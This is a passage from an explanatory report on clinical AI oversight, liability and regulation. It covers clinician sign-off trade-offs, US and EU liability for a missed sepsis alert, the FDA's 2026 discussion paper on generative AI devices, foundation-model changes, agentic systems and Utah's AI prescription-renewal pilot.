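The arithmetic is one argument against requiring sign-off, and delay is another. If a radiologist has to confirm a pneumothorax before anyone treats it, a correct flag at 3 a.m. may wait an hour. A nominal review can also give false comfort, because a regulator or hospital that counts on a human to catch errors may test the software less. Such a review also leaves the clinician to take the blame. *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, argues that AI should not transfer new risks onto the doctors expected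 to use it.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the researcher Ben Green's proposal to move oversight from individuals to institutions. An organisation would have to justify using a system and show evidence that it works, and a democratic body would review and approve it. People with the time and data to judge a tool would then be responsible for doing so. Hospitals would still need individual clinicians to oversee the tool's use, because a committee that meets every quarter can't notice that tonight's lactate result is missing.

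Oversight duties don't need a person to check every output equally. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the 100 cases it flags as least certain include 30 of them. A clinician who reviews only those 100, as accurately as in a full review, corrects 12 errors and overturns about three right answers. Errors fall from 50 to 41, whereas reviewing every case would raise them to 70. At five minutes per case, the work also falls from 83 hours to about eight.

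The MASAI trial tested something close to this in Swedish breast screening, with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists still read every mammogram in the AI group, but software sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The comparison group had the usual two readers. Reading work was 44% lower in the AI group. In results published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in that group had cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the comparison group. This is much stronger evidence than any of the vignette studies, because the trial followed real patients over time.

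For most clinical decisions in 2026, keeping clinician sign-off is reasonable, since few tools have been through a trial like that and the clinician usually has information the software lacks. The case for sign-off is weakest where the reviewer is less accurate than the software and has no additional information. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has set up a workgroup to draft guidance on tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor, so American boards may soon have to decide when sign-off is required.

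A hospital can check whether clinician review of a tool helps or harms by looking at the cases where the two disagree. For each one, it records the software's answer, the clinician's answer before seeing the software's, and the eventual diagnosis, then counts how often each was right. In the example with 1,000 cases, that means following up 60 disagreements. If review made no difference on balance, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 40 would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time. Most hospitals can't do this today because they record the clinician's final decision but not the initial answer.

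## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

When oversight fails and a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who owes compensation. Suppose the 67-year-old woman whose sepsis alert did not fire at 02:15 dies in intensive care a week later. If her family sues in an American state court, they could bring three claims.

| Claim | What the family must prove | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
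| Malpractice, against the nurse or doctor | Care fell below the professional standard and caused the death | Vital signs, access log, expert testimony |
| Negligence, against the hospital | The hospital chose, set up or monitored the alert carelessly, and this caused the death | Laboratory connection log, reasons for the threshold, past audits |
| Product liability, against the developer | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the death | Model card, a rerun of version 3.2, the company's risk analysis, complaints from other hospitals |

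### The nurse and the doctor

The software didn't alert the nurse, but the patient's logged vital signs met three of the four criteria in an older checklist for suspecting sepsis. The family's expert could testify that a competent nurse would have called a doctor whatever the software did. The defence expert could reply that many patients have similar vital signs after surgery without having an infection. A jury may sympathise with the nurse because she received no alert, but that doesn't excuse her if the standard of care required a call.

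Causation is probably harder to prove. If the alert had fired, the patient might have received antibiotics about three hours earlier. Christopher Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 sepsis patients in New York emergency departments and found that each hour of delay before antibiotics raised the odds of death by about 4%. Three hours would raise them by about 12%, which implies that the delay caused only about one in ten of these patients' deaths. Courts usually require proof that the negligence more likely than not caused the death, so the family would need an expert to explain why this patient was different, perhaps because she went into shock during those three hours. Some states also allow a claim for a lost chance of survival, with smaller damages.

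### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so the family can sue it over the nurse's conduct. In many states the hospital also owes patients duties of its own. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991) that these include maintaining safe equipment and enforcing adequate policies. The same reasoning could apply to an alert, though few courts have considered this.

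The family's strongest argument is that a failed laboratory connection kept the newest lactate result from the model. Their argument that the alert threshold of 60 was too high is weaker. The patient's score of 58 would have triggered an alert at a threshold of 50, but in the hospital's trial that setting doubled the false alerts and caught few extra cases. This reasoning is a good defence if the hospital recorded it at the time, including who chose 60 and why.

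Audits can help either side. If the hospital's own audit had ranked late lactate results as a serious risk and nobody acted on it, the family's lawyer would show the audit to the jury. State laws protect some safety reviews from use in court, but the protection varies by state. Avoiding audits for fear of creating evidence would still be a poor strategy, because the family could use the Joint Commission's guidance to argue that a reasonable hospital would have tested and monitored the alert.

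### The developer

Most states require someone who alleges a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The family could easily propose one in which the software treats a lactate result more than six hours old as missing and warns the ward. If rerunning version 3.2 with the current result gives a score of 71, that supports the claim that the old value mattered. The company would reply that its software worked correctly with the data it received and that the hospital's connection had failed. A jury could find both the company and the hospital at fault.

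The family could also claim that the company failed to warn about old inputs. A dated copy of the source attributes would show what the company told the hospital, and the risk analysis that HTI-1 required might show what the company knew. After 28 December 2026 the company no longer has to produce either, so a family suing over a later version may have less evidence.

### Obstacles in American courts

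Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody sold it commercially. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, insofar as they concerned the app's design. The sepsis alert produces a risk score like the New Jersey algorithm, but a company sells it. If a court decides that the alert isn't a product, the family has to prove that the company was careless. A design-defect claim would require similar proof, since the court would also consider whether the company could reasonably have done better.

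Another obstacle is the learned-intermediary doctrine. The maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risks and advise the patient. This makes sense when a doctor chooses an implant, but a nurse who receives an AI alert didn't choose the tool and may never have seen its model card. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot, Washington's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. That rule suits clinical AI well, because hospitals set a tool's thresholds and decide which staff will use it.

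Federal law can also block a claim against a device maker, which is called preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval bars most state-law claims about a device's safety, except those based on violations of federal requirements. Its earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left most claims about 510(k) devices intact, so patients could usually sue the maker of the X-ray triage device. The company might still argue that the FDA's specific labelling rule for its category preempts claims about warnings. The sepsis alert is exempt from FDA review, so its developer has no FDA decision to support a preemption defence.

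### Who pays under the contract

A contract between a hospital and a developer doesn't normally stop a patient from suing either, but it can determine who finally pays. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in 2009 that record-software vendors used "hold harmless" clauses to pass liability to hospitals and clinicians, even for faults the vendors knew about. The vendors reasoned that clinicians should catch the software's mistakes.

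Other contracts cap the developer's liability. Suppose the hospital pays $150,000 a year for the sepsis alert, the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, and the hospital settles with the family for $2 million. The hospital can recover at most 7.5% of the settlement from the developer, even if a design fault was the main reason for the old lactate value. The developer could fix the fault for every customer, but the cap leaves it little financial reason to do so.

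A better contract would make the developer cover losses caused by the model's design and the hospital cover losses caused by its own integration, staffing and choice of threshold. It would require the developer to carry enough insurance to pay, since a start-up with no money couldn't cover the losses itself. It would also give both sides access to the logs, which they need to tell which kind of loss occurred.

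### Cases and settlements so far

Few courts have decided cases about clinical AI. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) looked through hundreds of American decisions and found 51 in which someone blamed software for a physical injury. Most concerned conventional software. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a fault in a heart monitor's software burned a patient's heart during surgery. A Washington appeals court upheld punitive damages of $8.35 million against the manufacturer. The case was so costly because the company's internal records showed that it had known about the fault for years.

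Government lawyers have also brought cases about what developers disclosed. Practice Fusion, which made software for medical records, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to resolve federal investigations, partly because it had taken money from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records in hospitals. The state alleged that the company's advertised error rate, less than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries, was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

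Although these settlements did not compensate injured patients, they suggest that a false accuracy claim is easier to pursue legally than a missed diagnosis, because nobody has to prove what would have happened to a particular patient.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

Since real verdicts are rare, researchers have asked the public to judge invented cases. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose and harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not judge doctors who rejected the advice more favourably than those who accepted it.

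Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) tested whether participants would hold radiologists liable for missing a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. Each participant read one of five versions of a case, including one without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain-bleed case, 73% found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the AI had caught the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it.

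Participants judged a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI less severely when told how often the AI's flags were false, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The share who sided against the radiologist fell from 73% to 49% in one case, but only from 79% to 73% in the lung case, a difference that could be due to chance.

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before the AI flags it also matters to jurors. In a later study, 282 participants each read one of two versions of a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only about 53% blamed one who had also read it beforehand (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow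 lowers medical liability perception*, 2026).

If hospitals respond to this by requiring two readings, the requirement might protect radiologists more than patients. The patient did no better in the second version, and Everett and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy didn't depend significantly on whether they saw the AI's opinion first. A second reading also takes time that other patients need.

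Each of these participants read short written stories and judged them alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and have to agree on a verdict, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are still useful to lawyers deciding whether to settle, because they have to guess what a jury would do.

### The revised EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Patients can also recover for psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy, though the directive limits this to medically recognised damage.

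The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a corrigendum changed the date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. An X-ray device that a hospital in Lyon installed in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

Suppose the silent alert happened in an EU hospital that began using the software in 2027. The family would still have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive would help in several ways:

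- Disclosure: if the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
- Presumption of defect: the court presumes a defect if the developer doesn't comply with the order, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
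- Presumption of causation: if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- Complex cases: if the family still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, it may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes. The developer might show, for instance, that the patient's infection was already too advanced for an earlier alert to help.

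The rule on safety breaches connects liability to the AI Act. The directive's recitals mention products that lack logging functions required by law. Once the Act's logging duty applies to medical devices in August 2028, a developer whose alert keeps no adequate log could face a presumption of defect. Because of the two-year gap, postponing the AI Act also weakened this part of the liability rules, probably without many people noticing.

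Another gap in the disclosure rule is that the court can order the developer to hand over only what the developer has. If the hospital holds the log for 02:15, the family would have to get it through national rules on evidence from third parties or on patients' access to their data.

The directive also makes developers responsible for updates under their control. A company can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product, but it can't use this defence if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the alert's developer learned in 2027 that old lactate results lowered the score and didn't fix the problem, it could not rely only on the original version having met the standards of its time. If it supplied a fix and the hospital didn't install it, the developer would have a much better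 defence.

The hospital's failed connection would not reduce what the developer owes the family. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the harm, the developer must pay in full and can then try to recover a share from the hospital. A contract also cannot limit the developer's liability to the patient. Families don't have to work out how to divide the blame before they are paid, which is a large advantage over the American system.

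### Slow national laws and the missing claim against hospitals

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also describes uneven progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to create a presumption or a disclosure order that the national law lacks.

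Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, according to *Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS. Great Britain does not have to, and its 1987 product liability law leaves it unclear whether software sold on its own is a product. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a stronger claim than one in Liverpool over the same alert.

The directive doesn't cover a hospital's careless use of AI unless the hospital substantially modifies the product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped with such claims by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals and clinicians still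 depend on national law, so a family may find it easier to sue the developer even when the hospital made the worse mistake.

### The dispute of October 2026

American provider groups have asked for something closer to the European arrangement. They told the FDA that tech companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They were responding to an FDA discussion paper that drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on 19 October (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*). ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, also called for manufacturer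 accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

Clinical groups told the US health department in February that unclear liability was a key barrier to adopting AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026). MGMA, which represents managers of medical practices, wants Congress to protect practices from liability for the conditions of AI technology developed elsewhere.

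The providers are right that developers know most about a model's design. A practice with five doctors can't test or correct a language model. But giving providers a general exemption from liability would go too far. With the sepsis alert, the hospital, not the developer, maintains the laboratory connection, chooses the threshold and decides how many nurses work at night. If hospitals could blame the developer for these, they would have less reason to run silent trials and audits.

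Groups representing developers put more weight on the people who use the tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI companies and some health systems, asked the FDA to consider whether a human reviews the output, and how qualified that person is, when it judges how dangerous a wrong output would be. The Chamber also wants clear criteria, and duties in proportion to risk. CTA, a trade association for technology companies, had already told the FDA that few established protocols existed for monitoring generative AI after installation. It recommended partnerships between the agency, developers and health care organisations, and warned against burdensome mandates.

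The Chamber's point about how reviewers affect risk is reasonable, since a doctor who reads an answer carefully can stop a mistake. But there is a problem if the developer gets lighter regulation because a doctor reviews the answers, and the doctor then gets the blame when the review fails. A developer that relies on human review to justify a lower risk rating should at least have to run a trial with wrong outputs and show that reviewers catch enough of them.

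The FDA can require developers to test and monitor their devices, but state courts mostly decide who pays damages. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the agency already expects device companies to prove safety and effectiveness themselves, even if they build on another company's model. Stricter federal review could weaken patients' claims, because if the FDA put a generative device through premarket approval, *Riegel v. Medtronic* would bar most lawsuits against its developer. Families would then have more reason to sue the doctor.

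### Whether disclosure moves liability to clinicians

Many clinicians suspect that developers disclose limitations mainly to protect themselves, and disclosure can protect them against claims that they failed to warn. Suppose the X-ray company states that it never tested its device on portable machines, and a hospital uses it with those machines in intensive care. A patient harmed there will have trouble arguing that the company gave no warning, and the hospital will find it hard to justify using the device that way.

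Only part of the liability in this example moves away from the developer, and it moves more to the hospital than to the radiologist, who may not have seen the manual. In most American states, a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have made the product safer. Under the EU directive, a warning affects how much safety people can expect, but the developer can't use one to exclude its liability. Disclosure can also give patients evidence against the developer. If a company's own figures show that its device misses a quarter of cases in one ethnic group, it can't later claim it didn't know.

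The juror experiments also count against the simple version of the claim, because giving participants figures on the AI's false alarms made them more lenient towards radiologists who had overruled it. Without such figures, a juror may assume that the AI was nearly always right and that anyone who disagreed with it was careless. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on actual verdicts or settlements, so this evidence is only suggestive.

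How much a warning reduces the developer's liability should depend mainly on whether the person who receives it can act on it. If the ward screen had shown "lactate result 12 hours old" beside the score of 58, the nurse could have called the laboratory, and it would be fair to ask her why she didn't. She could not have acted on a sentence about old inputs on page 40 of a manual that only the hospital's administrators can open. A court should give the developer little credit for that sentence in a claim about what happened on the ward that night.

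## Generative and autonomous systems

The developer of the sepsis alert knows every input its model can receive, so it could add a warning about old lactate results. The alert reads the same kinds of data each time and returns one number. Generative AI tools, by contrast, write text, and many accept any question a user types. They often run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained.

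Three kinds of tool show the range of generative and autonomous systems in medicine. An AI scribe drafts a note from a consultation. A hypothetical diagnostic adviser lets doctors describe a patient and ask any question, then suggests possible diagnoses and next steps. A prescribing system renews patients' prescriptions, at first with a doctor's approval and eventually without it.

| Feature of the tool | What stops working | Why |
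|---|---|---|
| Writes free text | Simple accuracy figures | An answer can name the right disease and the wrong dose, so no single sensitivity describes the tool |
| Accepts any question | Testing before release | The developer can test only a tiny fraction of what users will ask |
| Gives varying answers | Rerunning the model after an incident | The second answer may differ from the one the doctor saw |
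| Uses another company's model | Disclosure and change control | The developer may not know what the training data were or when the model changes |
| Acts without approval | Clinician review | Nobody sees a mistake until it has taken effect |

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the agency's web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations for future submissions. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

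Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper, and warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies learned the agency's policy from its decisions on individual products.

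The FDA may already have cleared its first generative AI device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reports that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Its language model handles the conversation on top of a fixed protocol, and a clinician supervises. But MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported after the paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc hasn't started selling the product, or the news site may have missed it.

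### Two axes of risk

The FDA's framework places each function of a tool on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information that doesn't direct anyone, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this to the international standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

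An AI system can pose a high risk even if it only gives advice. Innolitics lists the FDA's examples, in which advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain carries a lot. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is rated less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

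The FDA didn't place these three tools itself, but its examples suggest roughly the following positions.

| Tool | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Lowest, because it only records | Usually limited, but severe if the note omits chest pain |
| Diagnostic adviser | Directs action when it recommends a test or treatment | Limited for an itchy rash, severe for chest pain |
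| Prescriber, with a doctor approving each renewal | Acts under supervision | Moderate for most blood-pressure tablets, severe for a blood thinner |
| Prescriber, alone | Fully autonomous | The same |

The scribe may not belong in the table, since the FDA notes that documentation tools may not be devices. The adviser is the hardest to place because its position depends on what it is asked. A doctor might start by asking about gout guidelines and, twenty messages later, ask whether to stop a patient's blood thinner before surgery. The FDA would judge such tools on realistic whole conversations. It seems safest to place the adviser according to the most dangerous question it will answer. The developer could lower that risk by making the adviser refuse some questions, but would then have to show that it refuses them reliably and doesn't refuse too many others.

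The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but says companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them, and it wants worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also warns that if a small difference in position brings a much heavier burden, companies will design products around the boundary instead of the risk. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't link positions to specific amounts of evidence or to the three existing device classes, so two reviewers could agree on where the adviser belongs and still ask for very different studies.

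The FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to check an answer. The Chamber objects to presuming this and would look instead at the safeguards between an output and a clinical decision. The presumption is a reasonable starting point, but the trials of automation bias suggest that clinicians aren't very good at checking answers either.

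### Testing software as boards test doctors

The FDA is considering evaluating generative tools in a similar way to doctors, who are not tested on every possible patient. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* likens the approach to board exams followed by supervised practice.

The exam part is called benchmarking and involves no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which developers would choose according to the device's use and risk:

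- Safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the tool's approved scope, and admitting uncertainty
- Clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses by weight, and clear communication
- Generalizability: consistent answers when someone repeats or rephrases a question, and performance across groups, including people with different dialects or reading levels
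- Agents: planning and carrying out several steps safely

Developers would have to test the finished product as hospitals will use it. A start-up that built its product on a well-known foundation model couldn't rely on that model's exam scores.

The supervised-practice part, clinical confirmation, has five possible forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. The developer runs the adviser on past patients' data.
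2. The developer runs a silent trial on live cases.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the adviser's answers on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

A high-risk tool would need more of this evidence, and the FDA says that some devices might not need a prospective study.

The hardest question is what counts as a pass. Innolitics reports that two standards are under consideration for questions with no single right answer: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The second could be very lenient. Generalist doctors with reference materials scored 36% on the difficult cases in Microsoft's study, so an AI adviser could match them and still be wrong nearly two times in three. A panel is a better standard for advice that a doctor may act on at once. Lenz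 makes the more basic objection that the FDA doesn't discuss how developers should write design requirements, which normally determine the pass marks.

A further problem is that public test questions may have been in the foundation model's training data. The FDA acknowledges this and asks whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

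The analogy with doctors also has limits. An examiner who sees a doctor calculate a child's dose correctly can assume that the doctor would notice if a patient were a child, but can't safely assume the same of software. The Chamber has a related objection to the word "competency", which suggests a general, human-like ability, and would rather test specific tasks. It is right about the word, but most of the ten elements are already specific tasks, so the practical disagreement may be small.

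### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the FDA is also asking whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after release. Developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for drift.

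Innolitics strongly favours less study before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release captures one version of the software at one moment and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells help with this kind of testing, but its point about capturing only one version is sound for a product that changes every few months.

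Monitoring catches harm after it has begun. Suppose tests before release suggest that an AI adviser gives one dangerous answer in 5,000, but the true rate is one in 1,000. If doctors ask it 20,000 questions a day, it will give about 20 dangerous answers a day. Independent clinicians who review 200 random answers a week will find one about every five weeks, by which time the adviser will have given about 700. Even then, one finding wouldn't prove that the rate was higher than the company had claimed.

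Reviewers could do better by concentrating on questions about chest pain, stroke and other emergencies. But the trade is best suited to errors that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate, and least suited to rare, fatal ones.

It also depends on whether the FDA can enforce the monitoring. Lenz thinks the ideas for oversight after release may require new legal powers, while the ideas for testing before release seem to fit existing processes. She adds that the FDA has endorsed this kind of trade for other devices in its guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

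### A foundation model replaced overnight

Suppose the start-up behind the diagnostic adviser rents its foundation model from a large AI company, which switches all requests to a newer version one night. The next morning, a doctor describes a 58-year-old man with sudden, tearing back pain. The adviser suggests a muscle strain and lists a torn aorta, which can kill within hours, fifth. With the older version, it would have listed the torn aorta first.

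The AI company knows about the change, but the start-up knows only if its contract requires notice or its own tests detect a difference. The doctor sees the same screen and the same adviser version number as the day before, and neither the hospital nor the FDA has heard about the change.

Innolitics has proposed that developers rerun a fixed test every night to catch such changes. Suppose the start-up uses 200 stored cases, of which the old model usually gets about 180 right. The start-up will notice if the new model gets only 165. But suppose only four cases involve a torn aorta, and the new model misses two that the old one caught. If it does equally well on the rest, the total falls to 178, which looks like ordinary variation. The start-up therefore needs to track the most dangerous conditions separately and ask each question several times.

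If the adviser is a device, the start-up is responsible for retesting it, but doctors are already using the new model by Wednesday morning. The AI company has no duty to retest it, because FDA quality rules generally don't apply to companies that make only components. The start-up must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety, and may need a new submission unless a change control plan covers the change.

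Existing rules offer some protection against unannounced changes to a supplier's model. ISO 13485, the quality standard that the FDA's rules now incorporate, calls for written agreements, where applicable, that suppliers will announce changes before making them. A start-up that rents a model without such a term has arguably failed to control its supplier. The FDA asks how companies should detect these changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's options for handling changes in general range from a note in the company's own files to authorisation before the change takes effect.

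The best protection is a contract that keeps the adviser on the old version until the start-up has tested the new one, so that the start-up chooses when to switch. This can't last forever, because AI companies retire old models, and if the new model is better for most patients, they lose out during the delay.

No general rule requires the start-up to tell the hospital which foundation model it uses or when that model changes. If the start-up claims the decision-support exemption, federal rules won't require a description of the adviser after 28 December. A hospital should ask in its contract for advance notice of changes and a log of both the foundation model's version and the adviser's. Otherwise, an investigator looking into the missed aorta would see no sign that the foundation model had changed between Tuesday and Wednesday.

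### Telling the FDA in confidence

The FDA has proposed a Foundation Model Device Master File to address part of this problem. An AI company could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device developers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the company's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in health care, results by patient group, and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials noted that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

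This would help an FDA reviewer, who could otherwise learn little about a model that the start-up didn't build. But the start-up might not be able to read the file, and the hospital certainly couldn't, so the FDA might know more about the adviser's foundation model than the company selling the adviser. The FDA also concedes that AI companies have "limited incentive to disclose". A firm that earns most of its money outside medicine may see little reason to hand over its training details for a few medical customers.

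Article 53 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give businesses building on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. This documentation would be more useful to the start-up than a confidential file, although it doesn't guarantee notice before an overnight change to a model.

### Systems that act in several steps

Agentic systems plan and carry out a series of steps, often using other software. Such a system might read a kidney test result, lower a drug dose, send the new prescription to the pharmacy and book a repeat test. If each step in a five-step task is done correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task will be done correctly only about 90% of the time.

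The FDA asks whether AI agents need extra testing and oversight, but it doesn't propose separate rules for them and notes that some won't be medical devices. As Innolitics describes it, the FDA's benchmark for agents would check whether a system stays within safe limits, recognises when another program has failed, and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The last check is probably the most important, because a doctor can't take back a drug that the patient has swallowed.

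### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all responded.

Among industry groups, the Chamber wants the two axes to guide risk management but not to determine a device's review route. Medical Alley, a health-technology trade association, asked for a framework based on capability and autonomy, according to Targeted News Service. In an earlier round, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated review pathways (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

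Vaidya reported that hospitals and other providers want developers held responsible. This matters for monitoring because the FDA is asking how to divide that work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, wrote in an op-ed about autonomous prescribing that doctors must trust that systems have been "rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care" (Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). That requirement is hard to reconcile with accepting more uncertainty before release.

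The clearest evidence of what patients want comes from responses to the FDA's 2025 request for comments on monitoring AI devices. Patients asked for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. If companies keep opposing new requirements, they can't also expect the FDA to accept weaker evidence in return for more monitoring.

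### Whether the FDA can regulate a doctor's work

Some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job and fear confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates products, while states license doctors. At an FDA advisory meeting, panel members disagreed about whether accountability for generative devices was part of the agency's role, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine (RAPS).

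The FDA's case for regulating the software itself seems strong. Federal law defines a device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, which covers many of these tools. The law also protects health care practitioners' freedom to use legally marketed devices, but this protection does not cover the products themselves. But the FDA has made it easier for opponents to argue that it is acting as a licensing board by using the language of medical credentials.

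Whether AI can prescribe is less clear, because federal law allows only a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe certain drugs. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the software. The bill doesn't seem to have passed.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the system has an automatic procedure for escalating cases. The state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract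 with safety and privacy terms. The software may still need FDA authorisation, because a state can waive only its own rules.

In Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said doctors were still involved when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the first results, although news reports often call the system autonomous.

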